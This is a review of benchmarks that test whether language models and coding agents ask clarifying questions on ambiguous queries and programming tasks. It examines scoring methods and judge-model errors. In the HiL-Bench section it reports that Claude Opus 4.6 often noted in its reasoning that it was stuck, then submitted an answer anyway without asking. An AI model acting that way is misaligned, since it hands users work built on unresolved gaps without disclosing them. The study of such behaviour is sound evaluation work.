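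In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it didn't notice the ambiguity. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice ambiguity mainly when it is severe, so the runs with stated assumptions may have had harder queries. The main reason to state an assumption is to let the user correct it, but the test had no user who could do so.

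Listing an answer for each reading also burdens the user, who has to read them all. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) argues that this suits someone using a search engine, who expects a lot of information, but not every user. In its tests on CondAmbigQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked very few questions. With all but one of the methods tested, it almost stopped asking when it could expect the user to correct a wrong answer. That seems a sensible reason not to ask, but counting clarifying questions would not distinguish this reason from overconfidence.

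Errors by the judge model also matter when asking is this rare. Su and Cardie used the label "only answered" for replies with an answer, no refusal and no clarifying question. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the time, never refused and asked 0.3% of the time, so at least 99.2% of its replies should have had this label, but only 91.7% did. The judge's labels were therefore inconsistent on at least about 43 replies, while it recorded only two as asking. It may not have applied the label to answers that mentioned another reading. The low rate of asking is still clear, but differences of a fraction of a percentage point between models mean little.

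### When the conversation continues

Su and Cardie's test ends after one reply. In *ClarifyMT-Bench*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep asking when the first clarifying question doesn't resolve the ambiguity. They began with 1,020 ambiguous requests in 12 categories, most of them written by language models and checked by people. Each request led to six conversations with different simulated users, making 6,120 in total.

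One request is "Can you plan a 3-day trip for me?" After a clarifying question, the precise user gives a city, dates, a budget and an interest in temples. Another user refuses to elaborate and says anything is fine. The model should now answer both users. The other four users are vague, off-topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong. One of them wants to stay in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower. The model should generally ask these four again. Replies must use the same two openings as in CLAMBER, so a reply that mixes an answer with a question can't receive credit for both.

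The table shows the percentage of correct decisions at each turn for five of the ten models Luo and colleagues tested. The last two columns give second-turn averages by type of user.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Answered when it should, turn 2 | Asked when it should, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 56.9 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 64.4 | 79.7 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
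| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1 | 56.3 | 66.5 | 36.2 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 38.0 | 22.0 | 46.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.4 | 50.6 | 20.9 | 84.8 | 44.5 |

Every opening request is ambiguous, so the score at turn 1 measures how often models ask a clarifying question. The average score across the ten models was 77% at turn 1, 54% at turn 2 and 49% at turn 3. Luo and colleagues conclude that models answer too early and that this gets worse as a conversation gets longer.

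The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. For all ten models, the turn-2 score is within one percentage point of the turn-1 score multiplied by the average accuracy across the six types of user. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 53.4% × 71.2% = 38.0%. This pattern suggests that a conversation counts as correct at turn 2 only if the model was also right at turn 1. If so, much of the fall comes from mistakes carried over from turn 1. Taken alone, turn-2 decisions were right 71% of the time on average, not far below the 77% at turn 1.

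Many of the second-turn mistakes were also unnecessary questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again in 63% of the conversations where the user had just given precise details, and Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again in 86% of the conversations where the user had declined to elaborate. Gemini's score probably rises in the third turn because that turn includes only the four less helpful users, with whom asking is usually right. Qwen2.5-7B fits Luo and colleagues' conclusion much better, since it nearly always asked at first and then usually answered after an unhelpful reply.

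Better evidence that models stop asking too soon comes from tasks where a program can check whether they have enough information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on puzzles with a known number of missing facts. The models recognised that they needed more information but underestimated how much. On logic puzzles with two missing facts, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high, and they often answered before they had enough information to determine the solution. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that agents that write database queries also stop asking too soon. Requiring them to ask more questions recovered much of the lost performance, although each extra question helped less than the one before.

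### Models from the second half of 2026

The newest models still ask infrequently on many tasks. *AM-Bench* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and other models, including builds of DeepSeek V4 from July and August 2026, on tasks with ambiguous or missing information. On average, they asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. The rate varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, so a model's training alone doesn't explain a low rate of asking.

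When recent models ask questions, they often ask about details that do not matter to the task. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a human or simulated operator knew facts that the model did not. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others were worded similarly but made no difference. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not.

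## How is asking tested when a programming task is unclear?

Testers can check a model's program automatically by running it on hidden tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. This lets them measure the effect of a wrong guess. One task in *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is "Write a function to sort a list of elements". The task doesn't specify ascending or descending order, so `sorted(items)` and `sorted(items, reverse=True)` are both reasonable Python solutions. Given the list [3, 1, 2], they return [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1]. The hidden tests accept only ascending order. ChatGPT chose descending order without asking, and its program failed.

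The usual score is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k programs written by a model passes all the tests. Testers have the model write n programs, count the number c that pass, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the probability that all k chosen programs fail. Suppose a model writes ten working programs for the sorting task, five in each order. Its pass@1 is 50%, but its pass@5 is over 99%, because five programs chosen at random almost always include an ascending one. A large k therefore hides how often the model guesses wrong. Mu and colleagues set k to 1 because a developer who received several programs would have to read them all and pick one. The pass rates in the rest of this section are also pass@1.

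### Editing clear tasks by hand

For *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) edited each task description in HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python tasks, to make it ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. They sometimes combined two of these edits, which gave 762 unclear descriptions in total. One original task is to write a function that returns a list "with elements incremented by 1", and its description shows the correct output for [1, 2, 3].

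| Version | Description | Output shown for [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "incremented by 1" | [2, 3, 4] |
| Ambiguous | "incremented by a number" | [2, 3, 4] |
| Inconsistent | "incremented by 1" | [3, 4, 5] |
| Incomplete | "incremented" | None |

The ambiguous version doesn't really need a question, because the example shows that the number is 1. Wu and Fard explain that cutting "descendingly" from "sort the array descendingly" may not prompt a question, since the examples can reveal the order, whereas "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)" can. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes a second version of the dataset, with stronger edits to some tasks that the first version had not changed enough to make a model ask.

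The prompt told models either to write code or to ask clarifying questions. Wu and Fard defined two measures of the first reply:

- The communication rate is the share of replies that contain no code.
- The good question rate is the share of replies that a judge model, GPT-3.5, labels "good", meaning that the questions would recover all the missing information.

The judge model also answered the questions, and the tested model then wrote its final program.

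GPT-3.5, which was also one of the tested models, had a communication rate of only 14%. Its pass rate fell from 66% on the original tasks to 31% on the edited ones. It asked most often about incomplete descriptions (32%, compared with 6% for each of the other two single edits), but its pass rate was still lowest on them, at 28%. Its pass rate on inconsistent descriptions was 53%, probably because a model could pass by following the text and ignoring the wrong example. The other four models had communication rates between 5% and 38%. All five models are now very old, so the results are more useful for understanding the measures than the models.

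The judge model made the good question rate unreliable. Only 5% of CodeQwen1.5 Chat's replies contained no code, yet the judge labelled 42% of its replies as good questions. Wu and Fard found that the judge sometimes gave this label to code with an explanation and no question. The judge also supplied missing details to models that hadn't asked for them. In a manual check, this happened in 33% to 41% of the replies without questions for four of the six systems. Some programs therefore probably passed because of information the model never requested.

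Wu and Fard also built an agent, Okanagan, that writes a program, asks questions about the task, and then rewrites the program. With GPT-3.5 as its model, it raised the communication rate to 73% and the pass rate on edited tasks from 31% to 40%. But on the original tasks, the pass rate fell from 66% to 27%. The agent often asked unnecessary questions about these tasks, and Wu and Fard scored only its first reply, which contained no program when it asked a question. An unnecessary question therefore counted as a failure, just like a wrong program, which seems too harsh when the user could answer in a few words.

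### Asking only when programs disagree

ClarifyGPT, the system that Mu and colleagues built, decides whether to ask by comparing several programs written for the same task. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes some inputs for the task. The system makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs from the same description.
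3. The system runs every program on the same inputs. If all the outputs match, it returns one of the programs without asking anything.
4. If any outputs differ, the system groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes clarifying questions.
5. The system adds the questions and the user's answers to the description, and the model writes the final program.

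On the sorting task, the system asked "Should the sorting be in ascending or descending order?"

This tests whether a question is needed, because it checks for a difference that would matter to the user. If two programs use different sorting methods but always return the same list, there is no reason to ask which method the user prefers.

Asking a model directly whether a description is ambiguous can work very badly, as it did with AmbigQA's questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, tried this with Claude 3.5 on clear descriptions and versions in which a word had several meanings. The model flagged 97% of the ambiguous versions, but its precision was 51%. With equal numbers of each kind, that means it also flagged about 94% of the clear ones.

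Comparing programs can fail too. If every program sorts in ascending order, the outputs match and ClarifyGPT doesn't ask, even if the user wants descending order. The inputs may also miss a real difference. "Remove duplicates" can mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or removing every copy, but programs for the two readings give the same output on any list without repeats. A bug can also make ClarifyGPT ask when the description is clear, because the faulty program's outputs can differ from the others.

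Yang and colleagues measured how often such disagreements occur. They had GPT-4 write five programs for each HumanEval description and five for each of four ambiguous versions of it, then checked whether each pair of programs passed the same hidden tests. An average of 14% of pairs differed for the clear descriptions and 28% for the ambiguous ones. ClarifyGPT asks if any two of its programs disagree, so it would ask more often than these percentages on both kinds of task. With a weaker model, disagreement may not indicate ambiguity. On another set of tasks, CodeLlama's pairs differed 50% of the time for clear descriptions and 48% for ambiguous ones, presumably because most of its programs were wrong.

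Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT on 427 unedited short Python tasks from an existing benchmark. Using GPT-4, the system judged 140 of them ambiguous. When ten people answered its questions, the pass rate rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, or about 42 more tasks. With answers from a simulated user, it rose to 78.7%. Both the people and the simulated user could see the tests used for scoring, so their answers may have helped the model with tasks that were difficult but clear. The gain shows that the exchange was useful, but it doesn't show that all 140 descriptions were ambiguous.

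### Counting the details that questions cover

*ClarEval* scores the clarifying questions themselves. It starts with 750 programming problems, 150 from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems from online programming platforms. GPT-4o edited each problem in three ways to produce 2,250 unclear tasks, which software engineers reviewed.

| Edit | Original | Edited version |
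|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | "return the sum of all even numbers" | "Write a function to process them" |
| Missing premises | "Find the shortest palindrome that starts with the given string" | "finds a palindrome using the given string" |
| Ambiguous terminology | "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" | "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'" |

Two measures apply to the model's first reply:

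key question coverage = |C| / |K|

premise identification rate = |I| / |P|

K is the set of points about the user's goal that the questions need to settle, and C is the subset that the model's questions cover. P is the set of missing technical details, and I is the subset that the questions identify. If a task doesn't specify the sort order or how to handle duplicates, a model that asks only about the sort order has a premise identification rate of 1/2.

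Neither formula penalises extra questions. A model that asks about the order, the duplicates and eight irrelevant matters scores 2/2, the same as a model that asks only the two useful questions. *ClarEval* says that key question coverage discourages excessive questions, but the formula does not. Every task in the test is also unclear, so the test cannot show whether a model asks unnecessary questions when a task is clear. The prompt tells models to ask rather than guess when an instruction is unclear. A high score therefore shows that a model can find the missing details when told to look for them.

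Across eleven coding agents, key question coverage ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 and the premise identification rate from 0.54 to 0.66, with GPT5-Coder highest on both. CodeLlama-70B, a much older model, had a coverage of 0.82, ahead of o3's 0.79. This may be because the measure rewards long lists of questions. The published breakdown by type of edit gives identical figures for the two measures, which must be a mistake, so it can't be used to tell which edits models notice most easily.

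A separate experiment measured how much the missing information mattered to GPT-4o. Its pass rate was 89.0% when it received the clarifications and 8.9% when it wrote code from the edited descriptions alone. Nobody tested whether GPT-4o could get those clarifications by asking, so the 80-point gap is the most it could have gained.

The pass rate was lowest after the terminology edits, at 6.7%, compared with 9.8% for missing goals and 10.4% for missing premises. The prompt for the terminology edits suggests changes such as replacing "prime number" with "special number", which remove information that no reader could recover. This may explain the low pass rate, because a guess should often succeed when a vague term leaves only two or three readings.

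### Separating the harm from the gain

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks unclear only by deleting text. Two PhD students removed one to three details from each of 419 LiveCodeBench problems. For each deletion, they wrote a key question that the deleted text answers, so the answers together complete the task again. The researchers then compared models in four settings.

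| Setting | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Complete requirement | The original description |
| Ambiguous requirement | The edited description |
| Interactive clarification | The edited description and the chance to ask questions, one at a time |
| Oracle clarification | The edited description with all the key questions and answers |

Suppose a model's pass rate is 50% with the original description, 30% with the ambiguous one, 35% after asking its own questions and 48% after perfect questions. The missing details lowered its score by 20 points (50 − 30). Its own questions recovered 5 of them (35 − 30), and perfect questions would have recovered 18 (48 − 30). The last 2 points (50 − 48) were lost because the model received the details in a dialogue instead of in the description. Without the ambiguous setting, a tester would see that the model scored 35% after asking and 50% on the original,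 but couldn't tell whether its questions had helped.

Fang and colleagues report that every model did much worse when the requirement was ambiguous than when it was complete. Tasks had an average of 1.65 missing details. Interactive clarification recovered some of the loss, and oracle clarification recovered more but still left models slightly below their results on the complete requirement. The table gives pass rates for interactive clarification and the complete requirement.

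| Model | Questions asked per task | Pass rate with interaction | Pass rate on complete requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

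Even when they could ask questions, the models scored 8 to 20 points lower on unclear requirements than on complete ones. Asking more questions did not reliably narrow the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the most, but many of its questions missed the key details, and it still lost 14 points. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before replying, it did slightly better on complete tasks but worse on unclear ones, and it asked no more often.

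### Better questions, similar pass rates

In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same unclear tasks and added 80 complete ones. They calculated precision and recall by matching a model's questions to the key questions, so any question about a complete task lowered precision. They compared a simple prompt telling the model to ask questions or write code with ClarifyGPT and their own method, CONTRA.

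| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Simple prompt | 59.3% | 15.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | ClarifyGPT | 20.0% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | CONTRA | 50.2% | 36.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Simple prompt | 44.7% | 31.8% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 17.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | CONTRA | 58.7% | 44.3% | 57.3% |

ClarifyGPT's low precision is consistent with the concern that bugs can trigger unnecessary questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it also found fewer key questions than the simple prompt did, perhaps because the model's programs often made the same assumption.

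CONTRA changes the comparison to address both problems. It starts with a possible question, writes two plausible answers, and has the model write three programs for each answer. It then runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. The question passes this check only if, on some input, at least two of the three programs for each answer agree on an output, and that output differs between the two answers. A question about whether to sort in ascending or descending order would pass, even if the model would normally always choose ascending. Because two programs must agree, a single faulty program can't create a difference between the groups. When Fang and colleagues removed this check from CONTRA with GPT-5 mini, precision fell from 36% to 28% but recall rose from 35% to 39%, which shows that the check discards some useful questions along with the unnecessary ones.

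CONTRA more than doubled GPT-5.5's recall but raised its pass rate by only about two points. With the simple prompt, GPT-5.5 had a recall of 15.1%, so it asked only about 104 of the 690 key questions and obtained a missing detail on at most 104 tasks. Its pass rate was 62.5%, so about half or more of its passing programs must have come from tasks on which it asked no key question.

### What a pass without a question can show

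A model may pass without asking because it guessed correctly or worked out the missing detail from the rest of the description or, in a full software project, from the existing code. It may also remember the original task, since HumanEval and LiveCodeBench are both public. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in *ClarifyCodeBench*.

Sometimes the deleted detail was never needed. In one *ClarifyCodeBench* task, a stack starts with 100 cards, and a program must carry out at most 100 operations, each adding or removing one card. The annotators deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has at least one card. But 100 operations can't remove more than 100 cards, so a program never has to remove a card from an empty stack. The tested model failed because its program started with an empty stack instead of 100 cards. Fang and colleagues blame the deletion, but the model had all the information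 it needed, so a model that passed without asking would have been right to do so.

The four tests treat a pass without a question differently.

| Test | Effect on the scores | What the pass can show |
|---|---|---|
| *HumanEvalComm* | Raises the pass rate but lowers the communication rate | Little, because the examples or the judge model may have supplied the detail |
| *ClarifyGPT* | Counts as a full success | The chosen reading matched the tests, but there is no label to show whether the task was unclear |
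| *ClarEval* | Earns no credit for coverage, whatever the program does | Nothing in the main test, which scores only the questions |
| *ClarifyCodeBench* | Raises the pass rate but earns no credit for finding key questions | The model didn't need an answer to pass, though it may have guessed or remembered the task |

*ClarifyCodeBench* offers the best comparison because its ambiguous setting measures how often a model passes without clarification. But it can't separate a lucky guess from a sound inference on a particular task. Testers could do this by giving each unclear description two sets of hidden tests, one for each reading, and a simulated user who wants the reading being tested, though none of the four evaluations does so. On the sorting task, a model that always assumes ascending order would pass one set and fail the other, while a model that asks could pass both. If the description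 did settle the order, one set of tests would contradict it, and the testers would know to remove the task.

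## Do coding agents ask when information is missing partway through a task?

A coding agent works in many steps, reading files, running commands and testing its changes. It can often find a missing detail in the existing code without asking. But it may not discover that something is missing until the program is half written, and by then the work may be based on a wrong assumption. Researchers test how agents handle this by hiding information from them as they work in real software projects and databases.

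### Hiding the details of real software issues

Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran their coding test, Ambig-SWE, in three conditions. The test uses 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, each a request to fix or change one of 12 Python projects.

| Condition | What the agent receives | Can it ask the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue, with hints from the developers' discussion of it | No |
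| Hidden | A shortened issue without the important details | No |
| Interaction | The same shortened issue | Yes, and the prompt requires it to |

In the interaction condition, the simulated user has the full issue and the hints, and knows which files need changing. The agent is told that the user has more details and that it should ask for them first. This condition therefore measures how much asking questions helps. A separate experiment tests whether agents ask when they have a choice.

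Every model fixed significantly more issues with interaction than in the hidden condition. The largest relative gain was 74%. Even with interaction, no model matched its own score in the full condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of that score, the two Claude 3.5 models up to 80%, and DeepSeek-V2 59%.

These percentages can overstate the value of the questions, because they include issues that the agent would have fixed without asking. For example, an agent might fix 60% of issues in the hidden condition, 63% with interaction and 70% in the full condition. It would then reach 90% of its full-condition score with interaction, but recover only 30% of the points it lost when information was hidden. The share of lost points recovered, as in the *ClarifyCodeBench* comparison, is a better measure of what asking achieved.

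The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and then asked about things they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 but obtained only slightly more information, and some of its questions were about details it could have found in the code. When Qwen asked which files to change, it still searched the code after getting the answer, until it found the same files itself. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user didn't know.

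### When a guess comes from memory

Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from its own knowledge. On one issue about two-digit years in dates, it recalled an internet standard for date formats and the conventions that other software follows. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that correct assumptions like this may have inflated its score in the hidden condition.

General knowledge of this sort would also help on a new project, but memory of the actual fix would not. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are public, so a model may have seen the corrected code in training. The shortened issues keep the project's specific terms, which could be enough for a model to recognise the problem and reproduce the fix. Its guess would then look like good judgement, and the missing information would seem unimportant. On a company's private code, the same model would not have seen the fix and might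 guess wrong.

Memorisation also makes asking look less useful. If a model passes in the hidden condition because it has memorised the fix, asking cannot improve its score on that issue.

### Encouraging agents to ask

To test whether agents ask by choice, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them either a full or a shortened issue and varied the instructions. In the neutral prompt, they told agents to ask if anything was unclear. In the moderate prompt, they told agents to check carefully for missing information before starting, and to skip questions only when sure nothing was missing. In the strong prompt, they told agents that success depended on having all the relevant details and that even minor ambiguities could matter. Each cell below gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the false-positive rate (unnecessary questions) and the false-negative rate (missed questions).

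| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% (8%, 44%) | 74% (10%, 42%) | 89% (3%, 18%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% (0%, 81%) | 84% (24%, 9%) | 76% (36%, 10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54% (0%, 97%) | 57% (2%, 90%) | 63% (6%, 66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% (30%, 31%) | 57% (8%, 83%) | 51% (4%, 94%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (46%, 57%) | 47% (95%, 9%) | 52% (93%, 6%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) |

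Strong encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 better at both parts of the decision. It made Claude 3.5 Sonnet ask about more than a third of the complete issues, and it made DeepSeek-V2 ask less often, for no obvious reason. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. The ranking therefore depends on the prompt's wording. With the neutral prompt, DeepSeek-V2 scored 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%, but with the strong one, DeepSeek-V2 scored 51% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76%.

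Claude Sonnet 4 might also score lower than 89% on real requests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with incomplete issues that people had written, and the real ones contained more code, error messages and links. A model could do well on the shortened issues partly by noticing that they contain unusually few of these.

The experiment counts only questions asked in an agent's first three turns, so it says little about gaps that appear later.

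### Giving the decision to a second agent

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested whether an agent asks better when it doesn't also have to write code. They used a similar set of shortened SWE-bench Verified issues. In the simpler setup, a single agent checked at every turn whether information was missing. In the other, one agent explored and edited the code while a second read the record of that work and looked for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the single agent fixed 61.2% of the issues and the pair fixed 69.4%.

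In *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, Vaughan (2026) reports more figures from the revised paper. With no user to ask, the agent fixed 54.8% of the issues. The pair asked about 68.8% of them. If the test used all 500 issues, that is 274 fixed and 344 asked about.

| | Issues | Fixed without a user | Fixed by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair asked | 344 | 153 | 227 |
| The pair did not ask | 156 | 121 | 120 |

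The whole gain came from the issues that the pair asked about. The pair did not ask about 156 others, on which the agent already did well, which suggests that it chose sensibly. Vaughan describes these issues as already clear, but they were shortened like the rest. A two-by-two table would count all 156 as missed questions, although the agent could fix more than three quarters of them without help. A question might still have helped the agent fix some of the other 36.

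The share of lost performance that the pair recovered is less certain. Vaughan reports a score of 70.4% with complete issues, which would mean the pair recovered 94% of the lost points. However, a summary of *Ask or Assume?* gives 70.4% as the score when the agent had a shortened issue and had to ask before starting.

The two setups also asked at different times. The pair asked 41.8% of its questions early in the task and 43.4% in the middle, while the single agent asked 43.9% late. When the prompt required questions, 97.6% of them came early. Vaughan takes late questions as a sign that the agent was slow to notice the missing information. That is plausible, although some problems appear only when the finished code is tested.

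With Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions on 87% of the issues and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with 3.1 for Claude. It also fixed 69.4%, so the extra questions did not improve the result. The method may not suit shorter tasks. *CONTRA* tests it for comparison on the edited programming problems of *ClarifyCodeBench* and reports that it often fails to ask necessary questions.

### Blockers that appear during the work

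In Ambig-SWE, an agent can ask most of its questions before opening a file. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, uses tasks in which the agent discovers much of what is missing only as it works. Half of its 300 tasks are software issues and half are requests for SQL database queries. The researchers took the software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro rather than SWE-bench Verified because leading models had memorised many of the Verified problems.

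People edited the tasks to add 1,131 blockers, which are gaps that prevent the agent from completing a task correctly. Each task has 3.8 blockers on average. Of the blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One request is for the number of "quick pit stops", but it doesn't define how short a quick stop is. Another is about countries in the Middle East, which different users might list differently. A third is for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

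Each blocker must have one definite answer that the agent cannot find in its files or reach by trial and error. The answer to one blocker must not reveal another. Agents can call a tool named `ask_human()`, which returns the stored answer if a question targets a blocker and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

To check that blockers appear during the work, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It could still ask questions, but the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself.

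They scored the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

question precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

blocker recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its precision and Ask-F1 would both have been 80%. The formula gives every irrelevant question the same weight, regardless of how much trouble it causes the user.

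### Full information compared with having to ask

The other main score is pass@3, which here means the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. The table compares agents that received all the answers in advance with agents that had to ask for them.

| Tasks | Model | Pass@3 with full information | Pass@3 when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
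| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
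| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The paper's text differs slightly from its table in places. The text gives the best pass rates when agents can ask questions as 38% for database tasks and 12% for software tasks, while the table gives 39.3% and 9.4%. The commentary on the test's public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, agrees with the table.

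These drops are very large, partly because of how Elfeki and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept a task only if their reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking, and if at least one model did well when given all the answers. An agent therefore has almost no chance of passing unless it resolves every blocker.

An agent can find well over half the blockers and still fail most tasks. As a rough estimate, if an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it will resolve all four in 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of its attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 36%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had a recall of 61% on database tasks, scored 39.3%. The same calculation gives much too low a figure for GPT-5.4, probably because its few successful questions were concentrated in certain tasks.

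Selecting tasks this way removes the lucky guesses and memorised fixes that complicate Ambig-SWE. It also ties the pass rate to recall by design, so a rise in both is not independent evidence that better questions lead to better work. Precision is less closely tied to passing. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models because many of its questions were irrelevant, but it had the highest pass rate because it still resolved about a third of the blockers.

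Elfeki and colleagues suggest that gaps are easier to notice in database tasks, where the rules are specific to one organisation, than in software tasks, where models can fall back on common practice. As this would predict, Claude and Gemini resolved a larger share of the blockers in database tasks, but both GPT models resolved a larger share in software tasks.

### How each model family failed

Elfeki and colleagues had a judge model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models' failures mostly came from acting on wrong beliefs. On the database tasks, for example, they usually chose the right tool but gave it the wrong values. Having someone to ask made little difference because these models seldom detected that information was missing.

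Claude Opus 4.6 noticed problems more often but didn't always act on them. In 45% of the failures that the judge attributed to misalignment with the task, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. This figure comes from database attempts without the `ask_human()` tool, when the model had no one to ask. With the tool, the share was still about 40%, which is stronger evidence that the model recognised problems without asking about them.

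Being able to ask questions helped Gemini 3.1 Pro on database tasks, where it gave up less often, although many of its questions were too broad. The model did not improve in this way on software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that training has given each model family a lasting pattern of failure. They tested only four models, two of them from the same family, so later models may not follow these patterns.

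### Newer models and other harnesses

The newest models score much higher. These are some of the results Scale Labs listed on 5 December 2026, all from agents that had to ask for the missing answers.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% |
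| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The leaderboard doesn't label this score, but nearly all the values correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, so it is almost certainly pass@3. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but averaged 24% in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by a similar amount. The setup has probably changed, so the new scores are safer to compare with each other than with the paper's.

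Even so, Elfeki and colleagues' finding that every leading model recovers only a fraction of its performance is out of date. By the rough calculation above, an agent must resolve about four in five blockers to score 80%. The list doesn't show whether the best models do this with a few precise questions or with many. In addition, the 5% limit on passing without questions applied to earlier models, and stronger ones may guess better.

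Whether an agent asks can depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which have their own ways of asking the user. With the standard settings, the agents rarely asked. Some of the tools discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code, which is when many of the blockers appear.

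Trinh and colleagues then added instructions on when and how to ask, as well as the `ask_human()` tool. Pass@3 rose from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Codex responded most to wording such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask". Claude Code improved more when the instructions told it not to treat hints in the code as a substitute for an answer. That instruction works in HiL-Bench because the answers are never in the code, but it would produce many unnecessary questions in ordinary work, where the code often does contain the answers.

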